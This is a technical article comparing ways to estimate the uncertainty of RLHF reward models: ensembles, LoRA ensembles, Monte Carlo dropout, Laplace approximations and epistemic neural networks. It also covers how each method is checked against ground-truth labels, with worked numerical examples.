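# Comparing uncertainty methods for reward models against ground-truth labels

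## Reward models, their uncertainty and the ways to check it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers usually build it on a pretrained language model, the backbone, and train it on human comparisons between responses. They mainly use the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses with a high reward, and in best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

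Searching for responses that a reward model scores highly tends to find bad responses that the model overrates. An ordinary reward model's score doesn't reveal this problem, because the model outputs only a number, whether or not the question resembles its training data. Researchers have therefore added uncertainty estimates. An ensemble trains several models and measures how much their scores disagree. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of one network switched off. The Laplace approximation fits a probability distribution around the trained weights. An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input, and uncertainty is measured by how much the output changes as that input varies. These estimates are useful only if they are high where the reward model is wrong, and checking that requires an independent way to tell when the model is wrong.

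### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To turn such labels into scores, nearly all reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

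If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner, so in the first example it is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

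The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 2 and 1. This is harmless in a single model but causes considerable problems when someone compares several.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A predicted probability near 50% may mean that the two responses are about equally good, so labellers would split over them no matter how many were asked. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or real disagreement in the labels and which more data of the same kind does not remove. The model may also have had too little relevant training data to tell the responses apart. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels could reduce. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, studied comparisons between summaries and suspected that aleatoric uncertainty varied so much from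 pair to pair that it often obscured the epistemic uncertainty.

Several models together can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, gives the standard decomposition. The total variance of a predicted label is the variance between the models' predictions (the epistemic part) plus the average variance within each prediction (the aleatoric part). Suppose four models each give A a 50% chance. The variance between them is 0 and the variance within each prediction is 0.25, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If two models instead give A a 90% chance and two give it 10%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic and only 0.09 is aleatoric.

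How total uncertainty divides into epistemic and aleatoric parts depends on what one assumes about the reward. *RewardUQ* follows the usual practice of treating the reward as a fixed function and only the label as random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other researchers treat the reward as random too, with a Gaussian distribution, which gives it an aleatoric part of its own. The labels give little help in choosing between these assumptions because most datasets record only one winner per pair. Preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 then end up as the same label, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out.

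### Too few labels and wrong labels

When labels are scarce, many different reward functions fit them about equally well but score new responses differently. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models at each of several sizes, identical except for their random seeds. On familiar data, their accuracy varied little. The largest models predicted preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. An ensemble can detect this kind of disagreement.

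Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction cause a different kind of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists among the common faults of preference data the fluent wrong answer that annotators prefer to the right one. Imagine a type of question on which they do so 80% of the time. The reward difference that best fits those labels is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer. If several models each learn from a separate sample of 100 such pairs, their estimates of the 80% will scatter with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. With 10,000 pairs each, the scatter shrinks to 0.4 points. The models now agree almost perfectly, and every one of them ranks the wrong answer first. More labels of the same kind have removed the disagreement and left the error where it was. (Random slips do less damage. If annotators who know the right answer tick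 the wrong box one time in ten, the fitted difference shrinks but keeps its sign.)

Real labels probably contain consistent faults. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from their data, and the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias towards answers that agree with the view expressed in the prompt. This bias favours whichever side the user takes, so a dataset that covers both sides of a debate does not cancel it, and a reward model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake.

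Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced such tendencies from the training labels to the reward models. In 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The researchers then rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, and compared the majority verdict with the preferences of four reward models trained on the same data. The models contradicted the majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness. For lists, where the labels were most skewed, they did so in only about 15% of cases, so a skew in the labels need not be a mistake. These figures are averages over the four models and don't show how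 often all four were wrong on the same pair. But since the average error rate for jargon and for vagueness is above half, at least three of the models must have been wrong together on some of those pairs.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, divide a model's expected error into three parts: label noise, bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over all possible training runs, and variance is the scatter of single runs around that average. Disagreement between models estimates only the variance, because estimating the bias would require knowing the truth. It underestimates even the variance when all the models train on one dataset and differ only in their seeds, because it misses how predictions would change with different data. To measure this on an artificial curve, Jiménez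 and colleagues trained 200 networks, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets, and compared their spread with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble. The ensemble's estimate was too low, and it stayed low in a region where the fitted curve was clearly wrong. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

That experiment used a simple regression, but the argument does not depend on the size of the network, and the problem is if anything worse for reward models. Bias in this decomposition is measured against the process that generated the labels, so where annotators are consistently mistaken, a model with no bias would reproduce their mistake. Ensemble members can also share errors when the labels are correct. Eisenstein and colleagues show a long reply that every member of an ensemble rates highly even though it fails to answer the question, and they argue that all the members may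 extrapolate in the same wrong direction on unfamiliar responses.

### What can stand in for the truth

An experiment that counts a reward model's errors has to treat some label or reward as correct. The choice of this ground truth limits what the experiment can find.

Sometimes researchers define the true reward themselves, which lets them measure every error exactly, though in a simplified world. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) simulated a choice among three options with known rewards and added Gaussian noise of known size to the estimates. A policy that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that allowed for it. The simulation shows the benefit of accurate uncertainty but does not test a way of obtaining it, because the experimenters supplied the noise levels.

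A gold model is a reward model, usually larger or trained on more data, whose outputs an experiment treats as the truth. Gleave and Irving trained one on a full set of human comparisons, then sampled labels from it to train an ensemble on part of the data. Because the gold model gave the true probability of each label, they knew the aleatoric uncertainty exactly. This kind of test can show whether uncertainty is high where data were scarce, but it can't show anything about consistently wrong labels, because the gold model's labels are right by definition. If the gold model and the models under test learn from the same human data, they may also share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected this of their own evaluator and added a second one that had not seen the data. With the second evaluator, they found more cases in which the reward went up while quality went down.

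Curated or expert labels come from people who select or check the pairs more carefully than ordinary annotators do. The most common example is RewardBench, a benchmark with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. These labels can expose errors that a reward model learned from careless annotation. They usually mark one response as the winner without giving a probability, so they show whether a prediction was right but not how close the comparison was.

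Some answers, such as the solution to a mathematical problem or a program that must pass a set of tests, can be verified without relying on anyone's preference. Verification can reveal that a fluent answer is wrong even when every annotator and every model in an ensemble favours it. But it establishes only correctness, and much of what people want from a response, such as tact or a sensible length, has no correct answer to check against.

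### Three scores, and why calibration is not enough

Given a ground truth, the most direct test is the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, usually Spearman's. One ranks the cases by uncertainty, ranks them again by the size of the error, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a case's two ranks and n the number of cases. A value of 1 means that the two orders match, 0 that they have no relation. If five cases have uncertainty ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and error ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, then ρ is 0.8.

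Selective accuracy is closer to practical use. It measures how often the reward model is right after the most uncertain cases, say the top 20%, are set aside. If the uncertainty is informative, accuracy rises as more cases are set aside. A rise is weaker evidence about epistemic uncertainty than it may seem because, as Jiménez and colleagues note, methods score well on this test by capturing total uncertainty. *WildReward* (2026) plots accuracy against the share of pairs kept, using only the difference between the two rewards as its measure of confidence, without an ensemble or Bayesian approximation.

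The expected calibration error (ECE) compares predicted probabilities with how often the predictions are right. Predictions are sorted into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its actual frequency, weighted by bin size. If the predictions in a bin average 90% but are right 80% of the time, the gap is 10 points. If a dataset of preference pairs always lists the preferred response first, the actual frequency is 100% in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated prediction of 70% appears to be off by 30 points. *RewardUQ* therefore enters every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

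A reward model can be well calibrated even when its uncertainty doesn't help identify which predictions are wrong. Suppose two reward models each get 800 of 1,000 pairs right. Model X assigns its preferred response an 80% probability on every pair. Its calibration error is zero, but its uncertainty is the same for right and wrong predictions. Dropping the "most uncertain" pairs therefore means dropping pairs at random, and accuracy stays at about 80%. Model Y assigns 95% on 600 pairs, of which it gets 570 right, and 57.5% on the other 400, of which it gets 230 right. Its calibration error is also zero, but dropping the 400 less certain pairs raises accuracy to 95%.

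Gleave and Irving found that the averaged predictions of their ensembles were well calibrated against human labels, but the disagreement between members had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the error. A low ECE is also easy to obtain. *WildReward* reports an ECE of 2.76% after fitting two parameters, a scale and a shift, on half of the benchmark's pairs. If the scale is positive, this adjustment changes the probabilities but not their order, so it cannot make errors easier to find. Confident errors, which are wrong predictions with low uncertainty, are the most dangerous for users, and many can remain even when the ECE is small.

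### Uncertainty about a score and about a preference

Each of these tests starts from an uncertainty estimate, and it is easy to compute the wrong one for reward models. The Bradley-Terry formula lets each model add any constant to all its rewards for a given prompt. Suppose four models score two responses as follows.

| | Score of A | Score of B | A minus B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
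| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Model 3 | −1 | −2.1 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Model 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 2 points |

All four models score A above B by almost the same margin, even though their scores for A vary widely. The standard deviation of 2.5 comes almost entirely from the constants, which don't affect the choice between A and B. Intervals of one standard deviation around the two average scores overlap for most of their length, so comparing them would make the preference for A look doubtful. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble as a cautious estimate also fails. Model 3 gives both responses their lowest score only because its constant is low, and on another prompt a different model might do so for the same reason. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that without a correction the minimum and the median of such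 an ensemble are meaningless.

One remedy is to measure the spread of the differences. Another, which Eisenstein and colleagues adopted, is to add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. The penalty pulls that sum towards zero, which fixes the constant. If it worked perfectly in the example, the four scores of A would be 0.5, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04. *RewardUQ* and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system that uses uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, both include such a penalty, and *RewardUQ* calls it a crucial step that people often overlook.

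Reward models can disagree widely about a response's score while agreeing closely on how much better it is than another response. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models in the same way on the same data and used them to score the response pairs in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. On the reasoning pairs, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the preferred response's score but only 0.09 for the difference between the two responses' scores. On the chat pairs, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so a good part of the disagreement there was about how the two responses compared. A method that relied on the variance of raw scores would rate the reasoning pairs as more uncertain than the chat pairs, even though the models agreed far more closely on the reasoning comparisons.

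## How each method produces an uncertainty estimate

Each of these methods uses many reward functions where an ordinary reward model uses one, so a new response gets many rewards. Their average is the response's score, and their standard deviation, u, is its uncertainty. For u to measure epistemic uncertainty, the functions have to agree where the training data determine the reward and differ where they do not. The methods get this variation from different sources, some of which track the amount of data much better than others.

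*RewardUQ* turns the two numbers into an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant. It then pairs the top of one response's interval with the bottom of the other's to get the widest plausible range for the preference. Suppose response A has a reward of 2, response B has a reward of 1, both have a u of 0.25, and β is 2. A's reward then lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and B's between 0.5 and 1.5. The difference lies between 0 and 2, so the probability that A is preferred lies between 50% and 88%. *RewardUQ* used a β of 2 for ensembles of small heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian method, so equal values of u from two methods do not necessarily mean equal uncertainty.

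### Full ensembles

A full ensemble consists of several reward models, each with all its weights trained separately. To score a new response, one runs all K models and computes

r̄ = (1/K) Σ rₖ  and  u = √( Σ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

The models in an ensemble disagree because of random differences in their training. If they all start from the same pretrained model, the seed determines only the initial weights of the new reward head and the order of the training pairs. The models therefore begin with identical embeddings, and if pretraining gave two kinds of response nearly the same embedding, every model starts out with difficulty telling them apart. Varying the pretraining seed makes the models differ more, because each then has its own embeddings and its own way of extrapolating to unfamiliar responses. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of both kinds.

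Ensemble members can also differ in their training data. In a bootstrap, each member trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the original pairs. The sample is the same size as the original set, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct pairs. About 37% of the members never see a feature of responses that appears in only one pair, while practically every member sees many examples of a feature that appears in 100 pairs. The members therefore disagree most about conclusions that rest on few examples. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler variant that leaves each pair out of a member's data with a fixed probability, and recommends perturbing the data this way when labels are noisy and the noise varies from case to case.

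Preference labels are noisy. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) simulated human raters with a large reward model trained on human comparisons. Two simulated labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average, which is the rate a 75–25 split between raters would produce. Resampling reveals this kind of noise, but neither resampling nor collecting more labels helps with labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

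When an ensemble has few members, the standard deviation of their rewards, u, is a rough estimate. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard error of u is about 1/√(2(K − 1)) of its value, where K is the number of members. This is 35% for five members and 16% for twenty. With five members, a response with a u of 0.6 may well be no more uncertain than one with a u of 0.5.

### Small heads on a shared backbone

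A shared-backbone ensemble trains several small heads on one pretrained model. The backbone computes an embedding z of the prompt and response once, and each head computes its own reward from z. The formulas for the score and for u stay the same. A head can be linear, with reward θᵀz (a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates), or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one or more hidden layers. *RewardUQ* used 20 MLP heads with two layers of 128 units each.

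With linear heads, different starting points are not enough to produce disagreement. The training loss is convex, which means that it has no separate valleys for different heads to settle in. With real, partly conflicting labels, linear heads trained to convergence on the same pairs reach the same weights in every direction that the pairs constrain. MLP heads can settle in different solutions, but they too may grow alike. *RewardUQ* therefore adds two penalties to the usual loss, giving

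loss = average over heads of [ cross-entropy + (λ/d) ‖θₖ − θₖ,init‖² + (γ/n) Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)² ]

where d is the number of weights in a head, n is the number of preference pairs, and r⁺ and r⁻ are a head's rewards for the preferred and the rejected response. The term with γ is the centring penalty that removes arbitrary constants from the rewards. The term with λ anchors each head to its own random initial weights. Where the pairs give strong evidence, the cross-entropy term outweighs the anchor and pulls the heads together. Where they give none, only the anchor acts, and each head keeps the arbitrary opinion it started with.

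Both penalties seem to matter less in some settings than this reasoning suggests. When λ and γ were tuned separately for each of ten backbones, the selected settings had no anchor for two backbones and no centring for three. Without an anchor, the heads' disagreement has to come from their random starting points and the different solutions they reach in a single pass through the data.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten MLP heads on frozen embeddings from Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and also anchored the heads to their initial weights. In their Bayesian interpretation, each head's random function before training is a sample from a prior distribution over reward functions, and training should change it only as far as the data require. They weakened the anchor as the number of labels grew, so it was a hundredth as strong with 3,200 labels as with 32. Another setting scaled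 the heads' outputs to control how much they differed.

When the backbone is frozen, heads can disagree only about information in the embedding. If a correct proof and a subtly flawed one have almost the same embedding, every smooth head gives them almost the same reward, and disagreement between the heads won't reveal the flaw. Training the backbone as well can make the embedding more informative. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) starts its reward model from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model and updates the backbone's weights during training. The version that estimates uncertainty has an ensemble of MLP heads on the last-layer embedding, while the versions that need only a score have one linear head.

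### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between training only the reward head and training the whole model. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that the layer computes (W₀ + BA)a from its input a. In a LoRA ensemble, each member has its own corrections and its own reward head. Because the corrections act inside the backbone, each member produces its own embedding, and a new response must pass through the backbone once per member.

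*RewardUQ* takes its version from *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), which developed the idea for self-attention networks in general. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters of rank 16, each with a linear head, using the same anchored and centred loss as for the MLP heads. The anchor probably works less well here because the matrix B usually starts at zero, so every adapter initially leaves the backbone unchanged. Pulling B back towards zero therefore pulls the members towards the same embedding, and their diversity has to come from A, the heads and the course of training.

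LoRA ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds may be too similar. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) varied the adapters' initial weights and the order of the data. They report that Zhai and colleagues criticised plain LoRA ensembles for being too homogeneous and added a penalty that encourages diversity. The amount of variation this penalty creates depends on its strength, whereas an anchor preserves variation that came from a prior distribution. The cross-entropy loss still keeps the members' predictions similar on the training pairs, so the extra disagreement should appear mostly on other inputs, but its size has no natural scale.

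### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off units of a network at each training step, each with probability p, and scales up the remaining units to compensate. It ordinarily stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps it on during prediction. The method draws K random masks, computes the response's reward under each, and takes the mean and standard deviation of these rewards, as with an ensemble, but it requires training only one network.

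The masks can be applied throughout the network or only to the last embedding. Masking every layer lets the internal representation vary, but each prediction then needs its own run through the backbone. If only the embedding is masked, the backbone runs once and only the last layer's small calculation is repeated for each prediction.

For a linear head with dropout on the embedding, a little algebra shows what u depends on. A unit survives with probability 1 − p and is then scaled by 1/(1 − p), so its scaled mask has a variance of p/(1 − p). Since the masks are independent, the variances add up to

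u = √( p/(1 − p) · Σ θᵢ² zᵢ² )

This formula depends on the dropout rate, the embedding and the trained weights. The number of training pairs affects it only through the weights. Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout as an approximation to a Bayesian distribution over weights, but Osband and colleagues cite later work showing that the approximation can be very poor. One reason is that a Bayesian distribution narrows as data accumulate, while nothing in the linear formula forces the dropout spread to narrow.

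*RewardUQ* tested dropout in a model that has no reward head at all. It relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training a language model on preference pairs without first training a reward model. In the usual RLHF objective, the language model π, known as the policy, should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref. A constant τ sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

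r(x, y) = τ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the response and Z(x) the rescaling factor. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts two rewards. DPO puts the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the labels. The trained policy then acts as an implicit reward model. If τ is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 10 and lowered that of B by 5, the reward difference is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, and A has an 82% chance of winning.

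To estimate uncertainty, the method adds dropout just before the layer that turns embeddings into next-token probabilities. Training uses a new random mask for each pair. For a new response, the method applies 20 masks to get 20 versions of π(y|x), and computes an implicit reward from each, leaving the reference model unmasked. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and a mask affects every term. Longer responses are therefore likely to have a larger uncertainty u, even if the training data covered them well.

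### A Gaussian over the last layer's weights

The Laplace approximation starts from one trained model and estimates how far its weights could move before the model fits the data noticeably worse. Its simplest form applies only to a linear reward head on a frozen embedding.

Write Δ for the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(θᵀΔ), where σ is the logistic function. Before seeing any data, one assumes that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in, is, up to a constant,

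L(θ) = − Σ log σ(θᵀΔᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Training finds the weights θ* that minimise L. At the minimum the slope is zero, so near θ* the function looks like a bowl:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. Differentiating L twice gives

H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI

where pᵢ is the probability that the trained head gives to the recorded label of pair i. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L), and the exponential of minus a quadratic bowl is a Gaussian. The approximate posterior is therefore a Gaussian centred on θ*, with covariance H⁻¹. It is narrow in directions where the bowl is steep and wide where it is shallow. The reward of a new response is θᵀz, a weighted sum of Gaussian quantities, so it is Gaussian as well. Its mean is θ*ᵀz and its standard deviation is

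u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

No sampling is needed, and the variation corresponds to every head that the posterior allows instead of to a few trained examples.

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gives more weight to pairs on which the head is undecided. It is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Because the factor depends on the trained weights, one has to recompute the whole sum whenever the weights change. Das and colleagues dropped it to save that work when labels arrive in batches, and *RewardUQ* follows them. It uses

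H = Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI

(As written, the study's formulas also mix two priors. The loss for the weights uses the average over pairs, which makes its λ equivalent to nλ in the sum above, while H contains a plain λ. With 62,000 pairs, the prior behind the fitted weights is thus 62,000 times as tight as the one behind u.)

A two-coordinate embedding illustrates the unweighted version. Suppose that the two responses differ by 1 in only the first coordinate in 100 training pairs, and by 1 in only the second coordinate in one further pair. With λ = 1, both diagonal entries of H start at 1. The 100 pairs add 100 to the first entry and the single pair adds 1 to the second, so H = diag(101, 2). For a new response with z = (1, 0), u is √(1/101), or about 0.10. For z = (0, 1), u is √(1/2), or about 0.71, which is about seven times as large because only one training pair differed in the second coordinate.

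Neither number depends on whether the labels are correct. Switching the winner and loser of a pair turns Δ into −Δ, which leaves ΔΔᵀ unchanged. Suppose annotators preferred the wrong answer in 80 of the 100 pairs. The fitted weight is then about 1.31 in favour of the wrong answer, and u for z = (1, 0) is 0.10. If all 100 labels had been right, the weight would have favoured the right answer, but u would still have been 0.10. The unweighted u measures how many comparisons of this kind the training set contains.

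Putting the weights back changes u but not that conclusion. For z = (1, 0), u rises to 0.24 with the 80–20 split and to 0.49 with 100 unanimous labels. The unanimous case gives the higher value because the logistic curve is almost flat at high probabilities, so the data barely distinguish a reward difference of 3 from one of 5. How evenly the labels split now affects u, but reversing all of them still does not.

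The formula also gives the standard deviation of the difference between two rewards. This difference is θᵀ(z_A − z_B), so z_A − z_B replaces z. If A has the embedding (1, 1) and B has (0, 1), with the same H, their separate uncertainties are both about 0.71, almost entirely because of the rarely compared second coordinate. That coordinate is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.10. The intervals in *RewardUQ* combine the separate values of u, so they don't account for this cancellation.

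### The same example with other methods

The two-coordinate example also helps compare the Gaussian to anchored heads and dropout. To keep the arithmetic exact, suppose each pair records a reward difference of 1 plus noise with variance 1, instead of just a winner. The unweighted H then gives the true Bayesian posterior.

An ensemble of linear heads can draw its starting weights from the prior, here with a standard deviation of 1, and use an anchor of matching strength. Each trained weight is then a weighted average of the value that best fits the data and the head's own starting value. The starting value counts for 1/101 with 100 pairs and 1/2 with one pair. The heads' weights have standard deviations of about 0.01 and 0.5, compared with the correct 0.10 and 0.71. The ensemble is too confident in both cases, by a factor of ten with 100 pairs, because all its heads are trained on the same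 noisy labels.

Giving each head its own perturbed copy of the labels corrects this. If the added noise has a variance of 1, the best-fitting value varies between heads with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Combining both sources of variation gives exactly 0.10 and 0.71. An ensemble therefore needs varied starting points to represent ignorance and varied data to represent the noise in what it has learned. The ensembles of MLP heads in *RewardUQ* vary only in their starting points, which is consistent with the finding by Jiménez and colleagues that members trained on the same dataset disagree too little.

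Dropout, by contrast, gives a higher uncertainty in the direction with more data. If the noise averages out to zero in both directions, the fitted weight is 0.99 in the direction with 100 pairs and 0.50 in the direction with one, because the prior pulls the second weight halfway to zero. With a dropout rate of 10%, the formula for u then gives 0.33 in the first direction and 0.17 in the second.

| Method | u for z = (1, 0), seen in 100 pairs | u for z = (0, 1), seen in one pair |
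|---|---|---|
| Gaussian over the weights | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Anchored heads, same labels | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Anchored heads, perturbed labels | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Last-layer dropout at 10% | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Dropout gets the order wrong here because its spread grows with the size of the weights, and a small weight may mean either that a feature is unimportant or that the data contain little information about it. This calculation assumes a linear reward head trained without dropout. In a DPO policy, the masked embedding passes through a softmax over the whole vocabulary, and in a network with masks in every layer, the effects are harder to predict. The example shows that dropout can rank well-covered responses as more uncertain than poorly covered ones, but experiments are needed to establish how often this happens.

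### A confidence width from the embeddings

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reached a very similar formula from a different starting point. They wanted to bound the error of an already trained reward model. They argue that a language model's embeddings should generalise well because it learns them from an enormous body of text, but that the final weights, which turn an embedding into a reward, are less trustworthy because they come only from the preference data.

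Their theorem bounds the difference between the reward model's prediction and the true reward. With probability 1 − δ,

|r*(x, y) − r(x, y)| ≤ b √( zᵀ M⁻¹ z ) + constant,  where M = λI + Σ zzᵀ

The sum runs over all responses in the training pairs, both preferred and rejected. The factor b depends on the dataset and usually grows as δ shrinks, which corresponds to demanding more certainty. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of the embedding plus a bounded remainder. The error of the linear part is then at most the square root times the distance between the true and fitted final weights, and b is the upper limit on that distance. The remainder goes into the constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant when they compare responses and use the first term as the uncertainty.

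M adds up the embeddings of single responses, whereas H adds up the differences within pairs. Suppose that λ = 1 and that in all 100 training pairs the preferred response has the embedding (1, 1) and the rejected one (0, 1). The second coordinate, which could represent some property of the prompt, cancels in every difference, so the labels provide no information about its weight. H is therefore diag(101, 1), which gives the response (1, 1) an uncertainty of about 1.0. M counts every appearance of that coordinate and gives 0.10. M is better for checking whether the training data contain similar responses, while H better measures how well the labels determine this response's score. However, most of the uncertainty under H comes from the second coordinate, which doesn't affect a choice between two responses to the same prompt.

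The guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the network, which must be infinitely wide and have a positive definite neural tangent kernel, a matrix describing how training on one example affects the prediction for another. Zhang and colleagues defend these assumptions by citing earlier work on language models that used similar ones successfully. For a real model, the dropped constant may be a more serious problem. If the embedding misses something that determines the true reward, the reported uncertainty omits the resulting error because that error is part of the constant. The theorem also defines the "true" reward as the function that generated the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, so it includes any consistent mistakes in the labels.

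### Laplace over LoRA weights

A last-layer method treats the embedding as certain. Applying the Laplace approximation to every backbone weight would account for uncertainty in the embedding, but the Hessian has a row and a column for each weight, so it quickly becomes too large to handle. Yang and colleagues instead applied the approximation to the weights of a LoRA adapter.

They first trained a reward model with LoRA in the ordinary way. Afterwards, without further training, they computed the curvature of the loss around the fitted adapter weights and obtained a Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ, the inverse of the Hessian. A reward is not a linear function of the adapter weights, so they replaced the network with its tangent at the fitted weights:

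r_θ(x, y) ≈ r_θ*(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much this response's reward would change if each adapter weight moved slightly. The reward is then Gaussian, with the original prediction as its mean and gᵀΣg as its variance. For a linear head, the gradient is the embedding z, so the last-layer formula is a special case. Yang and colleagues linearised the model because others have often found that this predicts better than sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the full network with them.

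In the LoRA version, a response has a high u if its reward is sensitive to weights that the training data constrained only weakly, which can be anywhere in the adapted layers. The Gaussian still describes only the region around one solution, so the Laplace approximation misses any quite different set of weights that would fit the labels equally well. Separately trained ensemble members may find such a set.

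Yang and colleagues combine the two methods by applying the Laplace approximation to each member of an ensemble. They average the members' rewards and, assuming that the members are independent, give that average a variance of Σᵢ Λᵢ/K², where Λᵢ is member i's own variance and K is the number of members. The formula omits disagreement between members, so four members that each have a variance of 1 give 0.25 whether their rewards are identical or far apart. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since the members learn from the same pairs. Treating each member as an equally plausible account of the reward would instead give the average of the members' variances, which is 1 in this example, plus the variance between their rewards.

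### Epistemic neural networks and the epinet

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, the epistemic index v, which is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and outputs a reward r(x, y, v). Each value of v defines a different reward function. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of r(x, y, v) over many draws of v.

This is mainly a common format for the methods above. If v is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to K and selects one of K networks, the result is an ensemble. If v is a dropout mask, the result is Monte Carlo dropout. In the last-layer Laplace method, v can be the Gaussian noise that picks a set of final weights. Osband and colleagues prove that every Bayesian neural network, meaning a base network with a probability distribution over its weights, has an equivalent in this format. They also prove that some epistemic networks have no Bayesian equivalent with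 the same base network.

The format is meant to produce good joint predictions, meaning predictions about several labels at once. In the earlier example, four models that all give A a 50% chance predict that two independent labellers will agree half the time. If two models instead give A a 90% chance and two give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the predicted chance of agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Because the models disagree, knowing one label would help a good deal in predicting the next, which makes the uncertainty reducible.

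The epinet is their own design and is not simply an ensemble under another name. It is a small network attached to an ordinary one, and the total output is

base network(x) + learnable part(z, v) + prior network(z, v)

The index v is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking the features z from a language model's final hidden layer. In a reward model, the base network would give the ordinary reward, and the two smaller parts would make the reward vary with v.

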